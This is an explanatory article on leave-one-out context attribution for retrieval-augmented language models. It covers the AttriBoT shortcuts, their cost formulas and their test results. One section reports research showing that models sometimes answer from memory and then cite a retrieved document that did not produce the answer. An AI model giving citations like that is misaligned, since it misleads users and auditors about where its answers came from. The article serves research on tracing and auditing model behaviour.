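# Approximate leave-one-out context attribution for retrieval-augmented language models

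## What does it mean to say that a retrieved passage influenced an answer?

Leave-one-out context attribution measures how much each piece of text in a language model's input affected a particular response. It removes one piece, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much less likely the same response becomes. This is useful for systems that retrieve documents before answering, since their users often want to know which document an answer came from. The method is simple, but it requires a separate run of the model for each piece of text, and since 2024 researchers have been looking for approximations that need less computation.

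### Retrieval, tokens and probabilities

A language model on its own can use only what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights of the network. Researchers call this its parametric memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever also searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question, and the model receives those passages together with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name. Its document collection was Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

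In that early design, the generator read each retrieved chunk separately, and the system combined the predictions, giving each chunk a weight. The weights roughly indicated which chunk influenced which word. When one version of the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the chunk that mentions the novel had a high weight at the word "Sun", and after that the weights evened out. The same generator could finish the title without retrieved text, so Lewis and colleagues concluded that parametric memory was enough for the rest. Present-day systems commonly place all the passages in a single input and produce no such weights.

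Reading the retrieved passages doesn't show whether they influenced the answer either, because an answer can agree with a passage without depending on it. On one test set, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which a retrieved document overlaps with the model's training data. The model can then produce text entirely from memory that looks faithful to the document, and the output is the same as if it had used the document.

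Measuring a passage's influence requires a quantity that can change when the passage is removed, usually the probability of the response. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Because a product of many numbers below one becomes very small, researchers use its logarithm, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. A log-probability of zero would mean certainty, and lower values mean the response is less likely.

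Suppose a model is asked an invented question, "Who designed the Alder Bridge, and in what year did it open?", and replies "Lindqvist, 1932". If the reply is three tokens (the name, the comma and the year) with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, its probability is their product, 0.135. Its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.80, which is −2.0. Both figures apply only to this exact wording. The name could have a probability of only 0.5 even if the model always identified Lindqvist as the designer, because the reply could also have begun with her first name.

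A forward pass is one run of the model over an input. If the response already exists, one forward pass over the input and the response gives the probability of every token in the response. Writing a new response is slower because the model has to generate each token before it can compute the next.

### The leave-one-out score

The context is the retrieved text in the model's input, and scoring its parts requires deciding how to divide it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the parts sources. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a word, depending on the purpose. Retrieved passages are already separate units, but a passage may contain only one useful sentence in ten, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences as sources.

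Write Q for the question, C for the context and R for the response. The leave-one-out (LOO) score of source i, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it, is

**LOO score of source i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without source i)**

The first term is the log-probability of the response given the full context. The second is the log-probability of the same response with source i's tokens removed from the input and all other sources kept. Replacing those tokens with a placeholder instead might change the scores.

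R is the same string in both terms. After the passage is removed from the context, a forward pass computes the probability that the model now assigns to the original response, and no new response is generated. A new response could differ from the original by chance alone, and someone would have to judge whether the two meant the same thing. Rescoring the original response avoids both problems and also detects shifts too small to change what the model would write. For example, if the probability of a token falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the score is about 0.6, even though that token would still be the most likely one.

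Now suppose the retriever returned four passages for the question about the bridge. The first is a biography that names Lindqvist as the designer. The second is a town history that dates the opening to 1932. The third is a report on current traffic, and the fourth is a tourist brochure that dates the opening to 1934. The figures below are invented.

| Context | Log-probability of "Lindqvist, 1932" | LOO score of the missing passage | Probability with all four, divided by probability without it |
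|---|---|---|---|
| All four passages | −2.0 | | |
| Without the biography | −6.1 | 4.1 | 60 |
| Without the town history | −4.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Without the traffic report | −2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Without the brochure | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

The score of the town history is −2.0 − (−4.3) = 2.3. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so raising e to the score gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Here e raised to the power 2.3 is about 10, so the response is about ten times as likely with the town history in the input as without it. The biography has the highest score, followed by the town history, the traffic report and the brochure.

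The brochure's score is negative because removing the brochure makes the response more likely. With two dates in the context, the model gives some of the probability to "1934". Without the brochure, the probability of "1932" rises from 0.45 to 0.9. A negative score therefore means that the passage made this response less likely. The ranking is misleading here because it places the brochure, which had a large effect, below a traffic report that had almost none. The sign also doesn't show which date is right.

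Often only part of a response is in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore compute each source's score for a selected part of the response, given everything the model wrote before it. For the year alone, the town history would keep its score of 2.3 and the brochure its −0.7, but the biography's score would fall to zero because removing it affects only the name in this example. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a source's score for the whole response is the sum of its scores for the separate parts.

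No standard threshold defines a large score. For one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a source relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, which corresponds to a score of at least about 0.7 in either direction. In news summaries and answers to questions, they found that few sources met this threshold, even when the context contained many. In the example, the biography and the town history easily meet it, and the brochure barely does.

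*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a relative rule instead. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each remaining score by their total, and compares each passage's share with an equal share. In its example, four passages have shares of 63%, 35%, 2% and 0%, and an equal share is 25%. The first two passages therefore count as support drawn from the context, and the other two count as information the model mainly had in its parameters already. The scores don't seem to me to support that last inference.

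The traffic report scores near zero because it is off topic, regardless of what the model knew about traffic. A passage can also score near zero because another passage repeats it, a problem covered in a later section.

### What caused an answer and what supports it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) distinguishes two things that researchers had both been calling attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources whose content supports a statement, for instance by checking whether the statement follows logically from the source. Contributive attribution looks for sources that led the model to produce the statement. The corroborating sources would be the same if a different model had written the same sentence, but the contributing sources are specific to the model that wrote it.

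Worledge and colleagues formally defined contributive attribution for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained without the source. An appendix extends the idea to input text, where the comparison is with what the model would have produced without the source. LOO scores follow the second comparison, but they track the probability of the original wording, whereas Worledge and colleagues also wanted measures that respond only to changes of meaning. If a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers" with a source and "3,475,000 meters" without it, the source has not contributed in their sense, because the meaning is the same. It would still get a positive LOO score if removing it made the first wording less probable.

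A passage can cause an answer without supporting it if the model misreads the passage. Suppose the biography had said only that Lindqvist inspected the bridge. Nothing in the context would support the answer, and a corroborative method might return an empty list. The biography could still have a high LOO score, and someone checking the answer would find the misread sentence there. This is the main reason Cohen-Wang and colleagues give for wanting contributive scores.

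A passage can also support an answer without having influenced it. The usual example is the citations that many RAG systems print beside their statements. A model generates these citations the same way it generates other text, after being trained or prompted to cite passages that support what it says. Evaluators then check whether each cited passage supports the statement. Because both steps concern support, a model's own citations are a form of corroborative attribution, even if readers take them as a record of where the answer came from.

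Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate how a citation can be correct even though the cited document did not produce the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model that learned the answer in training can respond "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they call a citation "faithful" only if its document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

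To look for the behaviour, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for RAG, appended them to other documents, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it. The 57% figure comes from one model and from documents with planted text, and it rests on the assumption that a model that cites a planted phrase answered from memory. It has been wrongly repeated as a share of citations in general.

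A more direct test gives lower numbers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory by this test. The rate depends on how far the substitute is from the original value. For one model, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years away and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. In the four larger models, claims from memory were cited about as often as other claims, and software that checks whether a passage supports a claim distinguished the two no better than chance.

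### From erased words to removed passages

Researchers were removing parts of an input to explain a model's output before RAG existed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from sentences about films and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. "Masterpiece" had the highest score in their most accurate classifier. Negative scores helped to explain mistakes. One sentence with a negative label called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and the classifier did better without that word. Because the scores were based on the correct label, a negative score marked a word that had misled the classifier. An LOO score in a RAG system instead measures a passage's effect on the likelihood of the model's own response, which may be wrong, so a passage with a negative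 score may be the accurate one.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applies the same reasoning to training data, estimating how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example would measure this directly but is far too slow, so the paper uses influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that goes back to work by Cook and Weisberg in the early 1980s. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates for the 500 most influential training images closely matched the results of retraining. The signs mean the same thing as in context attribution. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative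 score means that removing it should raise that confidence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the problem its current name, context attribution, in 2024. They used leave-one-out as a baseline for their method. By construction, leave-one-out finds the single source whose removal most lowers the answer's log-probability, but they thought it might take too much computation to use. Later that year, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel set out to approximate the leave-one-out scores themselves.

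### One run of the model for every source

Removing a passage is much easier than removing a training example, because only the input changes and the model stays the same. Exact LOO scores can therefore be computed, but the obstacle is the number of forward passes. A context with |C| sources takes one forward pass with the full context and one more with each source removed, or |C| + 1 in total. The four passages about the bridge take five forward passes. An example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, on the weather in Antarctica, has a context of 98 sentences and would take 99.

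Each pass also processes more text as the context grows. For |C| sources of equal length, Liu and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic required grows in proportion to |C| × (|C| − 1), so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples it. They note that with a large amount of context, computing the scores can require orders of magnitude more arithmetic than generating the response. Their shortcuts aim to reduce the number of passes, the work in each pass or the size of the model used.

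## How do the shortcuts avoid running the full model once per passage?

Liu and colleagues presented four shortcuts at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Key-value caching avoids repeating identical calculations and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. The other three save work by estimating the scores. Hierarchical attribution scores whole groups of sources, proxy modelling uses a smaller model, and proxy pruning uses a smaller model first and the full model afterwards.

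### The cost of exact scores

Liu and colleagues count floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, a model uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass of a model with P parameters over n tokens takes about 2Pn operations. Suppose the context has |C| sources of T tokens each. Removing one source leaves T × (|C| − 1) tokens, and there are |C| sources to remove, so

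**cost of exact LOO scores ≈ 2PT × |C| × (|C| − 1)**

This count leaves out the question and the response, which are usually short compared with the context. It also leaves out the pass over the full context, because the target model already computes the probability of each token while it writes the response.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the average example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, had about 41 sentences and 1,250 tokens. For a similar context of 40 sentences with 30 tokens each, exact scoring takes 40 passes over 39 sentences each, so the target model processes 1,560 sentences in total. A model with 70 billion parameters uses 4.2 trillion operations per sentence, or about 6.6 quadrillion for all the passes.

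One unit of work means running the 70-billion-parameter model over one sentence, so computing the exact scores takes 1,560 units. All speed-ups for this case are calculated from the formulas, and running times on real hardware differ from them.

### Key-value caching

Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens in a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. In a step called attention, it compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to determine their weights, then mixes their values in those proportions. The next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the result.

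Models that write from left to right use causal attention, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values at a position therefore depend only on the text up to that position, as Zhang explains in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026). Two inputs that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text, so a program can store these in a key-value cache and start the second run where the inputs diverge.

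Caching suits LOO scoring because each input differs from the full context by only one source. The run over the full context has already produced keys and values for every token. To score source i, the program loads the cache for the text before source i, skips source i, and runs the model over whatever comes after it. In the Alder Bridge example, the context was a biography, a town history, a traffic report and a brochure, in that order. The model has to reprocess three passages when the biography is removed, two when the town history is removed, one when the traffic report is removed, and none when the brochure is removed. In total, it processes six passages instead of the twelve it would process without the cache.

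In general, |C| − i sources come after source i. Over all sources, this adds up to |C| × (|C| − 1) / 2, which is half the exact count. With 40 sentences, caching reduces the work from 1,560 units to 780. The real saving is a little smaller because the model must also reprocess the question and response in every pass. Liu and colleagues' definition places the question before the context, where the cache would cover it, but their prompts place it after.

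Very long contexts reduce the saving further. Zhang notes that the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the formula 2PT leaves out, grows with the square of the input's length. Caching saves about a third of this work instead of half, because the tokens near the end have the most earlier text to compare with and the model also reprocesses them most often.

The program can't also reuse the stored keys and values for text after the removed source. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from earlier text, so the keys and values contain that information from the second layer on. If the program removed the biography but reused the stored keys and values for the town history, the response could still draw on information from the biography, and the score would no longer measure the effect of removing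 it. Removing a source also shifts the position of everything after it, but that is easier to fix. Qi, Liu and colleagues explain in *RelaxKV* (2026) that a program can correct the positions in a cache by rotating the keys, but that this doesn't correct for the context in which the model computed them.

Faster RAG systems can have the reverse problem. Some compute a separate cache for each passage in advance and join the caches when a question arrives. *CacheBlend* (2024) pointed out that the cached passages then lack any attention to the text before them. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that each model answered correctly in a normal run but incorrectly without the context. With joined caches, the models answered between 19% and 100% of these questions incorrectly, depending on the model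 and the dataset, even with corrected positions. In one case, the model named an actress from a similar passage instead of the correct actress.

Recomputing selected tokens can repair much of this damage. On seven tasks with long inputs, Qwen3-14B averaged 52.8 with a normal run, 30.8 with joined caches, and 53.1 with the repair method of Qi and colleagues. Such a repair may be less reliable for the text after a removed source, because a model can answer correctly even when its keys and values are inaccurate. When Peng and colleagues recomputed the passage containing the answer, the models answered more questions correctly, yet the passage's keys and values still differed from those of a normal run by 23% to 30% (the range of medians across settings). LOO scores are often small, so errors of that size could easily distort them.

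Caching the text before the removed source has no such problem. Zhang loaded a stored cache into a model with 4 billion parameters and compared the continuation with a run from scratch. All 24 tokens matched, and the raw scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to rounding. Such differences might reorder sources with scores near zero, but they shouldn't affect the top of the list. However, the program must store the numbers at full precision. When Zhang halved the size of a cache by storing it as 8-bit numbers, only 16 of 32 tokens matched. Caches also take up a lot of space, with 3,774 tokens requiring 557 megabytes even for this small model.

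Standard software can also prevent caching from saving computation. To score a fixed response, a program appends it to the input and requests the probabilities of the input tokens. For such requests, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, ignores the cache and processes the full input again, according to its user guide. Computing LOO scores this way therefore takes as much computation with caching switched on as without it. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, a separate switch adds caching to each of the other methods.

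### Hierarchical attribution

Caching shortens the forward passes but doesn't reduce their number. Hierarchical attribution reduces the number by using the way text divides into larger and smaller parts. In a RAG system, the larger parts could be the retrieved passages and the smaller parts could be their sentences.

The program first removes one group of sources at a time and computes that group's leave-k-out score, where k is the number of sources in the group. It keeps the fraction β of groups with the highest scores and joins them into a shortened context. Then it removes one source at a time from this shortened context and computes a score for each, so sources in the discarded groups get no individual scores.

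Scoring sentences in groups works if a group's leave-k-out score is close to the sum of its members' LOO scores, because a group that contains an influential sentence should then have a high score. Liu and colleagues found a close correlation between group scores and these sums on paragraphs from HotpotQA. The assumption fails if sentences duplicate one another, because removing one copy changes little even though removing all of them can change a lot.

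Even if the assumption holds exactly, a group's total score can hide an influential member. In the bridge example, the town history had a score of 2.3 and the brochure had −0.7. Suppose these were two sentences in one passage and their scores added up. The passage would score 1.6, less than the town history alone. If the other sentence had lowered the answer's probability more strongly, the passage could have scored too low to be selected, which would also have excluded the sentence containing the answer.

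With H sources in each group, the first round takes |C| / H passes over |C| − H sources each. The second round takes β|C| passes over β|C| − 1 sources each. The total is

**cost of hierarchical attribution ≈ 2PT × [ (|C| / H) × (|C| − H) + β|C| × (β|C| − 1) ]**

For 40 sentences in groups of four, the first round takes ten passes over 36 sentences each, or 360 units. If β is 0.2, the program keeps two groups, which contain eight sentences in total, and the second round takes eight passes over seven sentences each, or 56 units. The two rounds together take 416 units, and the exact scores take 3.75 times as many.

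Most of the work here is in the first round. Larger groups would shorten that round but leave more sentences for the second. If the program always keeps two groups, groups of two sentences take 772 units, groups of five take 370, groups of eight take 400 and groups of ten take 500. The best group size increases with the length of the context. For text without paragraphs, Liu and colleagues suggest splitting it into sentences and grouping about ten together.

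### Proxy modelling

Another shortcut, proxy modelling, keeps every pass but runs it on a smaller proxy model. The target model still writes the response, and the proxy computes the LOO scores by comparing the probabilities it assigns to that response with and without each passage.

When a source is removed, the proxy model's log-probability for this response only has to change in roughly the same way as the target model's. The proxy doesn't have to be able to write the response. A small model might give "Lindqvist, 1932" a much lower probability than a large one does, and the scores could still agree, because a constant difference in log-probability cancels when the value without the source is subtracted from the value with it.

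Liu and colleagues mainly used smaller models from the target model's family as proxies. These have the same architecture, training data and training objective as the target but fewer parameters. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they used Llama models with 8 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion. For a Qwen model with 72 billion, the proxies ranged from 32 billion down to 0.5 billion. They also tried proxies from other families, which worked somewhat less well.

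If the proxy model has P′ parameters, the cost is

**cost of proxy modelling ≈ 2P′T × |C| × (|C| − 1)**

and the speed-up is P / P′, whatever the length of the context. With a proxy of 8 billion parameters and a target of 70 billion, it is 8.75. The proxy does the equivalent of about 178 units of work.

These are real LOO scores, computed in the full context, but they describe the small proxy model rather than the target model, and the two may have learned different things in training. Suppose that the large model had memorised who designed the Alder Bridge and the small one hadn't. Removing the biography would then have little effect on the large model and a large effect on the small one. A user reading the proxy's scores would conclude that the answer came from the biography, though the target model could have given it anyway. Such cases can occur even when the two models' scores correlate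 highly over many examples, and they matter most to a user who wants to know whether the target model relied on its documents or on its parametric memory.

Proxy modelling needs only the text of the target model's response, so it would also work for a commercial model whose owner doesn't release the parameters or probabilities. However, the user would have no exact scores to compare the estimates with.

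### Proxy pruning

Proxy pruning uses the small proxy model only to choose which sources the target model will score. The proxy first scores all sources for the target model's response. The program keeps the fraction α with the highest scores as a shortened context. It then removes each remaining source in turn from this context and uses the target model to compute a new score for that source.

The proxy model's ranking can be less accurate with this method, because it only has to place the influential sources among those the program keeps, not in the right order. The target model then determines their order. If the proxy ranks an influential source too low to be kept, the second round can't recover it.

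The cost is that of the proxy's scores plus that of the second round:

**cost of proxy pruning ≈ 2P′T × |C| × (|C| − 1) + 2PT × α|C| × (α|C| − 1)**

In the 40-sentence case, the proxy's round takes about 178 units. If α is 0.25, the target model then runs ten passes over nine sentences each, which takes another 90 units. The total is about 268 units, a speed-up of 5.8. Pruning is slower than proxy modelling alone because it adds a round with the target model.

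Proxy pruning and hierarchical attribution both run a low-compute round over everything, then an exact round over a few sources. In a long context, hierarchical attribution takes about 1/H + β² of the exact computation, and pruning takes about P′/P + α². The fractions kept, β and α, are squared because keeping fewer sources makes the second round's passes both fewer and shorter. If the program kept half of the sources, the second round would take a quarter of the exact computation.

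As the context grows, the speed-up depends on whether the program keeps a fixed fraction or a fixed number of the sources. With a fixed number, the second round always takes the same amount of computation, which eventually becomes a negligible share of the total. The speed-up then approaches H for hierarchical attribution and P / P′ for pruning. (The paper's appendix misprints the pruning limit as P in the last lines of the algebra.) The following table applies the formulas to the same settings with ten times as many sentences.

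| Method | 40 sentences | 400 sentences, same fraction kept | 400 sentences, same number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attribution, groups of four | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Proxy pruning, 8-billion-parameter proxy | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

The example commands released by Liu and colleagues keep a fixed number of sources, either three paragraphs or three sentences. They advise keeping three to five for questions that depend on only a small part of the context. Keeping three of the 40 sentences instead of ten would give a speed-up of about 8.5, but the proxy would have to rank every influential sentence in its top three.

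### Scores from a shortened context

After hierarchical attribution or pruning, the final scores are LOO scores for a shorter context than the one the model used to generate the response. They can differ from the LOO scores for the original context.

In the bridge example, pruning might keep the biography and the town history and drop the traffic report and the brochure. Without the brochure, the probability of "1932" rises from 0.45 to 0.9. Suppose that removing the town history as well would lower it to 0.02. The town history's score in the shortened context would then be the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.02, or about 3.8, compared with 2.3 in the original context. The score is higher because pruning removed the brochure, which gives a different date.

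Both methods keep only the sources with the highest scores, so they discard passages like the brochure. Someone looking for evidence against an answer would also have to keep the sources with the lowest scores.

A simple check can reveal some of these changes. To compute final scores, the program needs the log-probability of the response given the shortened context. Subtracting this from the log-probability given the full context gives the leave-k-out score of the discarded passages as a group. In the example, the response has a log-probability of −2.0 in the full context and about −1.3 in the shortened one, ignoring the traffic report. The difference of −0.7 shows that the discarded passages affected the response. A difference near zero would be reassuring but wouldn't prove they had no effect, because opposite effects can cancel out.

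The program could instead score the remaining sources in the full context. This isn't one of the four methods, but it would give exact LOO scores for every source left after the first round. With ten sentences left after pruning, the second round would take 390 units instead of 90, and the speed-up would fall from 5.8 to 2.7. With three sentences left, the speed-up would still be 5.3. Most users see short lists, for which the change adds little computation.

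The four methods differ in how approximate they are. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes existing fast methods as heuristics without formal guarantees of accuracy. That is true of hierarchical attribution, proxy modelling and pruning, but caching needs no such guarantee because it carries out the same calculation as exact leave-one-out.

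### Combining the methods

The compute needed for LOO scoring is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text it processes. Proxy modelling uses a smaller model, hierarchical attribution reduces the amount of text, and caching halves what remains in each round. Because the methods reduce different factors, their speed-ups multiply.

Liu and colleagues combined caching with each of the other three methods, and also with both proxy modelling and hierarchical attribution at once. In this last combination, the proxy model does all the scoring, first for the groups and then for the members of the highest-scoring groups. The speedups from proxy modelling and pruning don't multiply in the same way, because pruning already runs the proxy model over the whole context.

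For the case with 40 sentences, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Units of work | Speed-up | Model and context of the final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO scores | 1,560 | 1 | target model, full context |
| Caching | 780 | 2 | target model, full context |
| Hierarchical attribution | 416 | 3.8 | target model, shortened context |
| Proxy pruning | 268 | 5.8 | target model, shortened context |
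| Proxy modelling | 178 | 8.75 | proxy model, full context |
| Caching and hierarchical attribution | 208 | 7.5 | target model, shortened context |
| Caching and proxy pruning | 134 | 11.6 | target model, shortened context |
| Caching and proxy modelling | 89 | 17.5 | proxy model, full context |
| Caching, proxy modelling and hierarchical attribution | 24 | 66 | proxy model, shortened context |

The last row combines two sources of error, because its scores come from a different model and a different context. Its total is also the most affected by work that the formulas leave out. The target model already has a cache for the full context from writing the response, but the proxy model has to process all 40 sentences once to fill its own cache, then the eight remaining sentences once before the second round. These two passes would add little to a total of 1,560 units, but here they increase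 the total from about 24 units to 29 and reduce the speed-up from 66 to 53.

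## How fast and how accurate have the shortcuts proved in tests?

Liu and colleagues tested their set of shortcuts, AttriBoT, on question answering. The fastest combination ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out scoring, and the scores of small proxy models correlated closely with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer models.

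### The experiments

The target models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Each model answered questions about a text in its input. Liu and colleagues computed the exact LOO scores for its answers, then compared the output of each shortcut with them. They used three public datasets:

| Dataset | Text supplied with each question | Examples | Unit scored | Sources per example | Tokens per example | GPU-seconds to generate an answer |
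|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles | 1,000 | Sentence | 41.2 | 1,249 | 18 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | One Wikipedia article | 1,000 | Sentence | 50.1 | 1,592 | 19.6 |
| QASPER | One research paper on language processing | 998 | Paragraph | 38.2 | 4,116 | 51.7 |

A GPU-second is one graphics processor working for one second. Each server had four processors. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters ran on one processor, and larger models ran across several.

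Exact scores are slow to compute, so Liu and colleagues left out long texts. They cut each SQuAD article to its first ten paragraphs, dropped questions whose answer came later, and kept only QASPER papers with fewer than 60 paragraphs. They also removed the SQuAD questions that the article doesn't answer, so the results don't show how the shortcuts perform on such questions. These often come up in RAG systems, because the retriever can miss the right document.

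### How the accuracy measure works

In many tasks, only a few sources have much effect on the response, so Liu and colleagues measured whether a shortcut finds those sources and ignored how well it estimates the other sources' scores.

To decide which sources matter, they applied a statistical test for outliers, the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, to the exact LOO scores of each example. It begins with the highest score and computes

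**G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores**

If G is above a critical value, which depends on the number of scores, the source counts as an outlier. The program then removes that score and repeats the calculation with the rest until the highest remaining score no longer counts as an outlier. Liu and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05 and allowed up to 50 outliers per example.

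Suppose, as an invented example, that a context has 40 sentences. Two have scores of 4.1 and 2.3, and the other 38 are split evenly between 0.1 and −0.1. G for the highest score is 5.3, well above the critical value of about 3.0. With that score removed, G for the next highest is 5.9, which is also above the critical value. With both removed, G is only 1.0, so the test stops with two outliers.

The test works less well on short lists. The four passages about the Alder Bridge had scores of 4.1, 2.3, 0.1 and −0.7. G is 1.2 and the critical value is about 1.5, so none of the passages would count as an outlier, even though the biography made the answer 60 times as likely. With only four scores, a single high one raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which keeps G from ever exceeding 1.5. The measure is better suited to dozens of sentences than to a few whole passages. Liu and colleagues'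 version also detects only high scores, so it misses passages that strongly lower the answer's probability, as the brochure did.

The next step is to rank all the sources by their approximate scores and see how near the top the outliers are. Each outlier gets a fraction, which is the number of outliers at or above its position in the ranking divided by that position. The average precision is the average of these fractions. If the two outliers are first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If they are first and second, in either order, it is 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all the examples in a dataset.

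A high mAP means that the important sources are at the top of the list, but their scores may be wrong and the most important source may not come first.

### Measured speed

Key-value caching made exact scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice, against a theoretical 2 times. The outliers barely moved, as expected.

The largest speed-ups came from combining shortcuts. Liu and colleagues report a total speed-up of more than 300 times, which made scoring the sources about 30 times faster than generating the response. If both figures refer to the same setting, exact scoring takes about ten times as long as generating the response, and the fast version adds about 3% to the generation time. On HotpotQA, that would be 0.6 GPU-seconds on top of 18.

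A speed-up of this size probably requires the smallest proxy. For a context of 40 sentences in groups of four, the formulas for caching, proxy modelling and hierarchical attribution together give a speed-up of 175 times with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and 525 times with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. Hierarchical attribution contributes little to either figure because the groups in these datasets were small, with about four sentences per paragraph in HotpotQA and about three paragraphs per section in QASPER.

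The figures also measure processor time rather than waiting time. If the large model runs on four processors and the proxy on one, a 300-fold reduction in GPU-seconds makes the wait 75 times shorter. The 300-fold reduction is what matters to a company that pays for processors, but a user waiting for an explanation would notice only the 75-fold one.

### Measured accuracy

Liu and colleagues first tested the assumptions behind the shortcuts on HotpotQA. They measured agreement between the models' sentence scores with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter target. The correlation was only moderately lower, at 0.88, for the 1-billion-parameter proxy.

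In a test of hierarchical attribution, the score of each paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the scores of its sentences, both computed with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Proxy pruning works only if the important sentences survive the first round. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter proxy scored highest included 85% of the target model's outliers. Ten sentences chosen at random from 41 would include about 24%, so the proxy is a good filter, though it still misses about one outlier in seven. Keeping more sentences improves recall only slowly. Liu and colleagues report 90% recall when half of the sources remain, so about a tenth of the outliers were in the lower half of a proxy's ranking. This suggests that the two models sometimes depend on quite different sentences.

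This qualifies their advice to keep only three to five sources for questions of this kind. A shorter list can't contain more of the outliers than a longer one with the same ranking, so this proxy's top three to five sources on HotpotQA would include at most 85% of them. When missing a source would be a serious problem, as in a search for a planted instruction, keeping ten or more seems safer to me.

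Smaller proxies were less accurate, and keeping more paragraphs or sentences improved accuracy but reduced speed. Hierarchical attribution was most accurate when the target model did the scoring. Liu and colleagues recommend combining a proxy with hierarchical attribution because the losses in accuracy are not simply additive.

The mAP at the 300-fold speed-up appears only in charts, but the text also compares the fast scores at that setting with human judgement. In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences they considered necessary for the answer. Measured against these annotations, the mAP of the fast scores was only 10% lower than that of exact LOO scores. Liu and colleagues note that the shortcuts agreed more closely with the human annotations than with the target model's own scores.

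That result is encouraging for finding supporting evidence, but it is weaker evidence about what influenced the target model. Annotators mark the sentences from which the answer can be derived, and a small proxy model is likely to depend on the same ones. If the target model could already answer without those sentences, the fast scores would match the annotations but overstate how much the sentences influenced its answer.

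### Comparison with other methods

Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with four other ways of scoring sources. One was ContextCite, which removes many random sets of sources and fits a simple model to the results. The other three used, respectively, the target model's attention weights, the gradient of the response's probability, and the similarity in meaning between each source and the response, measured by a small text-embedding model.

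With Llama as the target, AttriBoT was Pareto-optimal on all three datasets, meaning that no other method was more accurate than the best AttriBoT setting at the same speed. It matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. Its fastest settings could take less time than comparing text embeddings, which doesn't require running the target model or a proxy.

The comparison with ContextCite somewhat favours AttriBoT, because accuracy was measured against the exact LOO score, which AttriBoT is designed to approximate. ContextCite instead learns from contexts with many sources missing at once. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* makes the general point that measures based on changes in likelihood tend to favour methods that rely on the same kind of removal. The experiments show that AttriBoT obtains LOO scores more efficiently, but not whether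 LOO scores are the better explanation.

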